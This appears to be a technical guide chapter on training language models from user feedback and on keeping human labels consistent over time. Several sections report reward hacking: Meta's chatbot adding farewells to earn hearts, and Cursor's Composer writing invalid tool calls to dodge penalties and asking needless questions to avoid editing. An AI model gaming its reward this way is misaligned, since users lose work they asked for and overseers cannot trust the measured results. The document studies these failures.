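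The monthly share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The engineers kept improving how they selected and cleaned the data during that time, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of learning from corrections. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without the corrections.

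Final versions of code can mislead too. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer may leave a quick workaround in place, which the tool then learns as the correct answer. When GitHub built a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it first trained the model on pull requests, which are completed changes submitted for review. The result was worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests leave out the intermediate steps and contain almost no cases where the programmer should make no edit. GitHub got better results by recording volunteers as they worked. Tencent's data did include cases where the tool should suggest nothing, about one for every ten others in a set of 50,000. With too many of these, the tool became less likely to suggest anything.

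### Preference training on pairs and single ratings

Preference training also uses the answers that people rejected. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Each ratio measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. The function σ turns the difference between the ratios' logarithms, scaled by β, into a number between 0 and 1, so β sets how strongly a given change affects the loss. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

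The loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it also falls if both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. The insurer's assistant could learn to stop saying that the policy covers the burst pipe without becoming more likely to state the 30-day rule.

Users rarely supply pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs from real ChatGPT conversations, in which signs of dissatisfaction were more than twice as common as signs of satisfaction. Each rejected answer was a reply that a user had complained about. The model being trained wrote the preferred answer after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, two rounds of training raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.7 to 51.7 and that of a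 14-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 58.3.

When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model to prefer replies that had satisfied users over its own replies, its score fell to 37.9. Using two of the model's own answers, one written with the complaint in view and one without, also worked less well than using real failures.

Most ratings concern a single answer, with no other answer to compare it to. A related method, KTO, can use them. It computes the same ratio for each rated answer, then pushes the ratio above a baseline if the user liked the answer and below it if the user didn't. But KTO treats every rating as correct. Of the insurer's 1,848 monthly ratings, 184 are thumbs-down on right answers and 80 are thumbs-up on wrong ones, so 14% would train the assistant in the wrong direction unless an assessor removed them first.

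### Meta's reward model for heart reactions

A rating scores only the answer that the user saw, whereas a reward model can score any answer. It also makes much more use of sparse feedback. Training has two stages. In the first, the reward model learns to predict the reaction by minimizing

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

where s is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the reward model predicted. In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximize

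J = average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for an answer that the language model has just written. KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model has learned only from the kind of answers users have already seen. Its scores for very different answers are guesses.

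*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, on user feedback. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts given on a person's first day were more strongly associated with still using the chatbot in the second week. That is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may give more hearts.

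Meta built a training set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Hearts are rare, so it oversampled them until 10% of the examples had one. A reply without a heart counted as 0, even though nearly all satisfied users left no heart. The reward model, based on a small version of Meta's Llama 3, learned to rank replies well. Given one later reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Its average score also tracked the change in the heart rate across ten earlier versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95), none of which Meta had trained to earn hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

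Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt the model wrote four replies, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the model towards it. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions of the trained model, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, the researchers assigned users at random to one of these versions, and each version answered at least one million prompts.

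| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Per million replies, users gave about 1,000 hearts to the baseline version, 1,097 to the middle version and 1,280 to the third. The larger increase is clearly not due to chance. The smaller one has a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user may send many.

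Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop. The percentages are also hard to interpret. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a 16% lower score doesn't mean 16% less help. The scores came from a fixed set of prompts, and the people in the live test did not judge helpfulness.

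The extra goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model scored farewells highly even though saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

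The rest of the change was mostly in tone, with more cheerful replies and more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They are therefore a reasonable measure of whether people enjoyed a reply, but a poor one of whether it was right. Pressure to please can also make a model sycophantic, which a team has to test for separately.

Han and colleagues trained the model for three goals at once, each with a fixed weight, so a gain in hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. They found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit that loss. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply scores high on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

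Few organizations could copy the method. The training set contained 100,000 hearts, which would take about 100 million messages to collect at one heart per thousand messages. The insurer would need seven years to collect as many thumbs-up.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, trains on users' reactions more directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea in 2025 using Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

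0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing it therefore increases the expected reward only if p is above 25%. Training then follows the policy gradient, the average of R × ∇ log π(a | s), where s is the state of the code, a is the model's action and R is the reward. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to its reward, or less likely if the reward was negative.

The formula holds only if the actions came from the version of the model being trained. After each update, Cursor therefore had to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often.

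*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, an assistant that edits files and runs commands for programmers. In each cycle, the system collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. Engineers then test the new version and release it if it shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day. Speed matters because training on reactions to an older version raises the risk of reinforcing a habit beyond the point where it helps.

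In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company reported these results itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and didn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. Still, whether an edit stays in the code is a more demanding measure than a heart reaction because it depends on what programmers did with the work, although an edit can also stay because nobody noticed a fault in it.

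Composer found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Both involved avoiding a penalty.

Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands by writing requests in a fixed format, known as tool calls. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a real attempt at a hard task earned an average reward of −0.4, for example, an invalid call was better because the discarded attempt carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by keeping examples with invalid calls in the training data and counting them as failures.

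**Needless questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable again.

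A reward of zero for doing nothing was deliberate in Tab, where making no suggestion is often the best response. In Composer, it let the model skip work that people had asked for without being penalized. A team designing a reward should work out what reward its model would get for refusing, asking a question, stalling or producing something the system can't score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving. The two cases only partly support this. Engineers found the needless questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and a programmer who gets one reasonable-sounding question has little reason to complain. At Meta, users' own reactions rewarded the farewells.

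After initial fine-tuning, GitHub trains its edit-suggestion model with reinforcement learning, but keeps users' reactions out of the reward. The reward comes from a large language model that grades suggestions against written criteria, which engineers keep revising. GitHub then runs A/B tests to measure how often people accept the suggestions. Over one summer it tried nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the current model. A model can exploit weaknesses in a grader too, but because GitHub hasn't trained directly for acceptance, the acceptance rate is a more independent check on whether the training worked.

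### Complaints as training material

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of users' complaints in conversation helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to questions that older models had answered. In one condition they gave it only the question, and in another they also included the old reply and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two open models from 2023, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new reply to the original question, using 20,000 conversations in each condition. For comparison, they also trained with KTO, using only whether users had been pleased or displeased.

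The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat. The short questions come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and the long ones are 500 requests from WildBench. The two tests use different scales, and the WildBench scores aren't comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Training | Vicuna, short | Vicuna, long | Mistral, short | Mistral, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
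| KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies, random conversations | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

On short questions, models scored best when GPT-4o-mini was shown the user's complaint before writing the new replies they were trained on. On long questions, they scored worse than when the complaint was hidden, and Vicuna fell below its untrained score. With conversations from LMSYS, showing the complaint again lowered scores on long questions, and it helped only Vicuna on short ones. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model, since training on new replies to randomly chosen questions produced most of the same improvement.

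Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Another of their results, from LMSYS conversations, fits this explanation. They had a reward model compare replies written with and without the user's complaint. It preferred the reply informed by the complaint 48% of the time when given both the question and the complaint, but only 19% of the time when given the question alone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, a model trained to answer the first message with a vegan recipe learns to add a restriction that most people don't want.

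### Learning from the user's next message

A language model can often improve its answers after a user complains, but the improvement disappears when the conversation ends. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses self-distillation to make the improvement last. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the same model after it has read the user's next message.

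Suppose the model has answered question x with y, and the user then writes the message o. The system goes through the tokens of the old answer and computes, for each one,

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ].

Aᵢ is negative if the message makes a token less likely, and training then lowers that token's probability. Training raises the probability if the message makes the token more likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The objection makes the words after "YES" less likely but doesn't affect "YES" itself. If the comma's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.03, for instance, its Aᵢ would be −3.0.

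Written as a loss, the method minimizes

The loss sums a KL divergence over the tokens of the answer: L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ).

The dot stands for every token the model could write next, and the bar marks the teacher, which stays fixed during each update. Nobody has to write a correct answer or train a reward model. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

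Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several open models on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. None of its other main scores fell. Training it on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead produced gains roughly half as large and lowered its score on hard mathematics and coding tasks from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on the hard tasks fell even with the selected conversations.

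The method measures how much a message changes the model's answer, not whether the user is right. If a handler at the insurer wrongly insists that the policy covers a house empty for 40 days, and this changes the assistant's answer, the assistant learns the error. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method does not by itself separate honest from hostile feedback, so the insurer would still have to screen the messages.

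Cursor uses a similar technique with hints that it constructs itself. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) gives the example of an assistant that tries to use a nonexistent tool in the middle of a task with hundreds of tool calls. That error hardly affects the reward for the whole task, so the training system inserts a list of the available tools at that point and trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the list as it does with it. This corrects one step without changing the rest.

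### Separating corrections from preferences

Self-distillation on a whole message can still make one user's preference the model's default for everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by having a language model split each message into parts and sort them into three types. A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is a refinement that suits only some cases, such as an analogy from the kitchen. A "Null" gives no usable direction, such as when the user moves on to ask for a poem.

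The Fix parts change the model's default behaviour. For these, the researchers average the following loss over the tokens of the old answer:

L = KL(G ‖ H) + λ KL(G ‖ B).

G is the probabilities from the model in training, H is those from the original model after it reads the Fix, and B is those from the original model without any feedback. The first term trains the model to make the correction, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the rest of its behavior from changing. The Spec parts train a separate add-on that reads each draft answer and either leaves it unchanged or requests a specific change, while the Null parts contribute nothing to training.

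Li and colleagues compared the methods on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO lowered this to 48.6 and 47.8, self-distillation on whole messages raised it to 49.6, and the selective method raised it to 55.9. On a second model, sending both Fix and Spec parts through the default pathway gave 51.1 instead of 53.2. The add-on also needed examples of when to leave a draft alone. Without them, the second model's instruction-following score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, because the add-on could disturb answers that already met the instructions.

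Gains from real users' feedback were smaller. The second model improved by 3.8 points on following instructions, by 2.5 on AlpacaEval and by about one in comparisons with the replies that users had originally received. The gains were probably smaller because the feedback was less useful. A language model rated it specific, relevant and usable for 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. In the real messages sorted for Qwen3-8B, only 19% of the parts were Fixes, while 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. Results from simulated users are therefore likely to overstate how much feedback from a team's own users will help.

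### What might explain the differences

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints add anything to a stronger model's answers, and found that they did not on long questions. Wang and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones, which are easier to beat. Measured against its untrained version, Liu and colleagues' Mistral model also improved greatly on long questions. But the difference in baselines does not explain Vicuna's decline, or why Wang and colleagues' preferred answers, which also drew on complaints, raised scores on long requests.

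This contrast may come from which model wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues' model wrote its own preferred answers, so training could change its response to the complaint without making it copy another model's habits. Copying a worse model can lower performance. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the original replies in their conversations, some of which came from GPT-3.5, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The replies that had satisfied users in Wang and colleagues' data also came from ChatGPT, which may be why training towards them did harm. But the studies also used different models and scoring methods, and none of them tested this explanation against the alternatives.

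Another difference is whether users can tell that the model has succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models interact with simulated users and trained them each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, the models did worse the more failures there were among the accepted attempts (a rank correlation of −0.81). In a customer-service task where customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked, 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Learning held up only where the judge kept failures out and users could see the outcome, and even then it could fade over many rounds.

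Programmers can run the code and usually find out within the hour whether an edit works, which may be why the most frequent live training happens in coding tools. Claims handlers are more like the simulated customers, since they overlook most wrong answers and may not learn of a mistake for months. If the insurer trained its assistant on thumbs-up ratings, it would reward answers that sound right to a handler with a customer on the phone.

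The insurer would do better to use ratings and complaints to find answers worth correcting. An assessor can then decide whether each complaint reveals an error or expresses a preference. Errors go into the training set with an answer the assessor has written or approved, and preferences become instructions the assistant follows for the people who share them. With a few hundred checked answers, ordinary fine-tuning is enough to start with. If the assistant still gives the old wrong answers after that, the engineers already have the data for DPO, because each record contains the answer the handler rejected and the one the assessor approved.

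## Keeping labels consistent over time

The assessors' corrections will only help the assistant if they mean the same thing by "wrong" in autumn as they did in spring. If the measured error rate rises in that time, the assistant may have got worse, the insurer may have changed its policies, or the assessors may have become stricter. People call all of these "label drift". *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) defines the term as a change in how common each label is, but discusses "manual labeling drift" under the same heading.

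### What can change

In the formulas below, x is a question and the assistant's answer, y is the correct label for that answer ("right" or "wrong"), and z is the label an assessor records.

Errors can become more common, as when an update doubles the assistant's errors of every kind. P(y), the share of cases with each label, then changes, while P(x | y), the kinds of case found under each label, stays the same. Assessors who relabel old answers still give them the same labels, so those labels remain valid. The team only has to adjust predictions that relied on the old error rate.

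The right label for a given case can change, which is a change in P(y | x). When the insurer cut its limit on empty houses from 60 days to 30, "Yes, the policy covers this damage" became the wrong answer for a house empty for 40 days. A rule change like this affects labels from a known date, and only for cases the rule covers. The team has to relabel the old examples of those cases, then update the document or retrain the model.

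The labellers' standard can also change while the cases and the truth stay the same, which is a change in P(z | x, y). An assessor might start marking answers wrong for leaving out the clause number, though nobody asked her to. If she then relabelled old answers, some of her labels would differ from the originals, even if she applied the policy in force when the answers were given. Retraining the assistant would be a mistake, because its answers have not got worse. The team has to choose a standard and make the labels match it.

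When labels change, whether the rule has changed or the labellers' standard has drifted depends on who is entitled to set the rule. Doctors agreed on a new definition of sepsis in 2016, one of several that *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning* lists. The same patient could then have a different correct label because the rule had changed. If one hospital's coders had quietly adopted that definition a year early, their standard would have drifted.

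Analysts can chart these probabilities over time, as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* does for hospital data across a change of diagnosis codes. But when labels are people's judgements, the chart shows z, not y, so a change in the rule can look the same as a change in the standard. A model's own outputs can also shift the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls this performative drift.

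### Adjusting scores when errors double

Suppose the insurer has a model that estimates the chance that each answer is wrong. The engineers calibrated it when 8% of all answers were wrong, so that, for example, 30% of the answers it scored at 0.30 were wrong. The share of wrong answers has since doubled to 16%.

Out of every 1,000 answers that scored 0.30, 300 used to be wrong and 700 right. Wrong answers have since doubled from 8% to 16% of all answers, so the 300 become 600. Right answers have fallen from 92% to 84%, so the 700 become 639. The share that is wrong is now 600 ÷ (600 + 639) = 0.48, and the insurer should read a score of 0.30 as a 0.48 probability that the answer is wrong.

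The general rule uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an error at the new rate ÷ odds of an error at the old rate).

Here the odds are 0.429 × (0.190 ÷ 0.087) = 0.94, or a probability of 0.48. Strictly speaking, P(y | x) has changed too, but only because the score leaves some doubt about each answer's label, and the correct label for each answer is the same as before.

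The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so assessors can still read the highest-scoring answers first. A fixed cut-off would need to change, because assessors who read only answers scoring above 0.40 would skip some that are now 48% likely to be wrong. The correction assumes that every kind of error doubled. If the assistant had only started misreading flood clauses, scores for flood answers would need a larger increase and other scores would need none. The insurer can check by comparing the corrected scores with an assessor's labels on a fresh random sample.

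### How standards move

People can change their criteria within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who work with language models use a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. A model had extracted names from 100 tweets, and participants graded its outputs as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

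Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Loosening the criterion this way would have raised the model's pass rate even though the model hadn't improved.

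The sessions lasted about an hour and used a task the researchers supplied, so they are better evidence of how criteria form than of how they change over months. An earlier paper, *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014), called the same idea concept evolution and found that people labelled more consistently with tools that helped them refine a category as they worked.

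*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five content moderation experts, who refined their definitions by looking for borderline images. The paper builds this habit into a system that works in rounds. In each round, the system shows borderline images, and users label them and give their reasons. The system then proposes new wordings of the definition and keeps the one that best reproduces all the labels so far. In 18 sessions with non-experts, the resulting classifiers scored more than 3% higher than those from definitions people had refined by hand. One weakness is that early labels, which people gave when their idea was still vague, count as much as later ones and can keep the definition from improving.

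The evidence for drift over several weeks is weaker. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group may not have become more lenient. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score would have to change by 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was real.

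The study still shows how a repeated item can protect a team from a false conclusion. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first ratings, and the ideas it then selected scored 0.29 higher. Subtracting each person's rating change on the repeated idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The correction is noisy because there was only one repeated idea per person, but the tuning had no clear benefit.

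People also contradict themselves without any change of standard. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators gave a different answer to a repeated item about a quarter of the time. These changes tend to cancel out, whereas a new standard moves labels mostly in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether figures of speech in research papers were annoying, with 80 repeats hidden among the items. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The other's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days.

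An assessor's labels may also change because of tiredness. One person whose image labels are used in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. This person also failed four of ten attention checks, which an assessor who had only become stricter should still pass.

Drift distorts comparisons less than it distorts absolute rates, provided that assessors judge both versions in the same period and in mixed order. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) collected new labels for a set of searches used to test search engines. The overlap with the old labels was only 0.15, but the two sets ranked the search systems similarly (a correlation of 0.897). If its assessors have become stricter, the insurer could therefore still learn which of two assistants is better,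 but not whether its error rate has risen since spring.

### Checking the standard with an anchor set

Suppose the measured error rate rises from 8% to 14% although the engineers haven't changed the model. The assessors relabel their anchor set, 200 answers from an earlier random audit, each stored with the policy in force at the time. They originally marked 16 of these answers wrong (8%) and now mark 28 wrong (14%). The answers are the same, so the standard has become stricter.

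Assessors need the stored policy here. If they judged a 2025 answer by the 2026 policy, a difference caused by the rule change would look like a change in the standard they apply.

The team should also look at which labels switched. The rise of 12 errors could come from 14 answers switching from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Random switching would produce a split this uneven only about four times in a thousand. But the same rise could come from 28 answers switching to wrong and all 16 original errors switching to right. Random switching would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten, and careless labelling would be the more likely problem.

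By the current standard, the error rate is 14% for both the old answers and those in the latest audit, so the insurer has no sign that the assistant got worse. It can't rule out a modest decline, though, because a comparison of 200 old answers with 400 new ones has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Relabelling 200 answers takes ten hours. The insurer could spread this over a quarter and mix the old answers with new ones, so assessors don't know which they are judging. It should keep anchor answers out of training, and replace some each year because assessors may start to remember their earlier verdicts. A random anchor set shows how far the overall error rate has moved. A separate set of borderline answers would reveal a shift sooner but exaggerate its size.

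The same people, or people with the same training, should do the relabelling. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes how, between 2002 and 2004, a specialist reread 1,858 prostate biopsies that other pathologists had graded in 1990–92. The specialist reclassified 171 (38%) of the 454 biopsies that had a Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive a cancer looks, of 6. Because a different person read the same slides, the result mixes a change over time with a difference in expertise.

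Automated judges need an anchor set as well, because a supplier can replace the model behind a judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If the gap between its scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed, since changes to the product can't affect those items. When alarms about the product and the judge occur close together, Li's rule attributes them to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product.

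Li also found that a common test, repeated after every new item, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. The more often the test is repeated, the more likely it is that random variation will be mistaken for drift. The insurer should either test on a few fixed dates or use a method designed for continuous checking, as Li did.

A judge can also keep giving the same verdicts after its grading criteria change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 16.8% of verdicts changed in one set of tests and 32.2% in another. After revising a guideline, the insurer should use relabelled anchor answers to confirm that its judge follows the new version.

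### When hospitals changed their codes

In England's hospitals, a change in the labelling standard disrupted systems already in use. The health service monitors hospitals partly by comparing actual deaths with the number predicted by a statistical model that relies on diagnosis codes. In April 2017, coders received new guidance to record sepsis as the main diagnosis more often, for example when a patient had pneumonia with sepsis. Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues (2022) found in *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* that admissions with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 71,400 to 179,760 in a year. The guidance changed again in April 2018 to leave the order of diagnoses to clinical judgement, and the number fell to 135,140.

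After the first change, many hospitals reported more deaths associated with sepsis, which led them and the national regulator to investigate. Others reported fewer, and some of these were running programmes to improve care. Across England, the death rate among patients with sepsis as their main diagnosis fell from 17.8% to 16.8%, but the group now contained different patients. Atkin and colleagues could not separate any single hospital's improvement from the national changes. A hospital could therefore have investigated a problem it didn't have or credited a programme that had no effect.

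Standards can also change without an official start date. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* reports that use of explicit sepsis codes was fairly stable until 2011 and then tripled over seven years. The rise began before the United States changed its coding system.

That change, in October 2015, replaced the diagnosis codes with a list five times as long. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) describes a model trained on insurance claims up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. On later claims, its ability to rank patients by risk declined gradually and then fell quickly between October and December 2015. The researchers had translated the old codes into new ones, but some diagnoses still appeared about twice as often immediately after the switch. The codes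 also supplied the model's inputs, so changed labels may explain only part of the fall.

In other cases, a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities become wrong. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for three conditions on later records from two German hospitals. All the models ranked patients as well as before. At one hospital, the predicted risks of sepsis and delirium no longer matched the observed rates, while those for kidney injury still did. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, while the kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory results. The researchers suspect this explains the difference but didn't test it. The mismatch didn't measurably affect how useful the models would have been for decisions.

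Both studies replayed old records, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four clinical systems in live use and found that calibration often worsened before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. A team that monitors only ranking may therefore notice a problem late.

Recalibration is an easy repair because it adjusts the model's probabilities without retraining it. But it fits the model to whatever the coders now record, even if the coders have become less accurate. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises teams to find the precise cause of a problem before deciding whether to recalibrate or retrain.

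### Guidelines, overlaps and old labels

Assessors should read some outputs before anyone finalizes the first guideline. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested at least 20. Each later change to the guideline should have a version number, a date, a reason and an example of a case whose label it changes. *PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled medical texts, compares early practice with the final rules. For example, annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but later did. They then applied the final rules to the whole collection.

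Two assessors should label some of the same answers every month. When one leaves, she and her replacement should overlap for a while. Otherwise, if the replacement marks 12% of answers as wrong where the old assessor would have marked 8%, the insurer could mistake a change of staff for a decline in the assistant. But if two assessors who talk every day become stricter together, their agreement, as measured by Cohen's kappa, can stay high, and the change will show only when they relabel old answers.

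New assessors also learn on the job. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured this by having people label the same texts before and after their main task. The insurer could have each newcomer redo her first 50 labels after a month, and discard her early labels if many of them change.

When a guideline changes, the insurer needs a rule for its old labels. The urgency depends on what it uses them for.

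| Use of the old labels | When to relabel | If that costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Before the next comparison of versions | Remove the affected questions |
| Training examples | Before the next training run, for cases the change covers | Leave the affected examples out |
| Anchor set | At once, keeping both sets of labels | Relabel a random half |
| Past monthly error rates | Only for one period, to link the old and new figures | Mark the break on the chart |

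Test questions need relabelling first, because an assistant that follows the new rule would fail a test marked by the old one. The insurer can use its feedback records to find the training examples that a change affects. If 300 of 4,000 examples concern empty houses, relabelling those 300 takes 15 hours, compared with 200 hours for the full set. If nobody can tell which examples are affected, assessors can relabel a random 100 and see how many labels change.

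Discarding old labels is sometimes sensible. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues dropped one hospital's records from before 2017 because the hospital had since made great efforts to recognize delirium, and the earlier labels probably missed cases. This left them with less training data. Whatever the insurer decides, it should keep the old labels on file, because it can't measure the next shift without them.

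### When the new standard is better

A stricter standard may be an improvement. The assessors who found 28 errors in the anchor set may have learned to notice missing time limits, in which case 28 is closer to the truth than 16. Making them return to the old standard would then discard what they had learned. Trying to stay consistent can also lead people to give labels they don't believe. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave an output a bad grade just to match earlier grades.

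Medical specialists deliberately revise their grading standards. According to *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*, they refined the Gleason system at a conference in 2005 and introduced a new five-level scale in 2014. The specialist who regraded the old biopsies had finished by 2004, so these formal revisions can't explain the new grades. Specialists may already have been grading differently before the standards changed.

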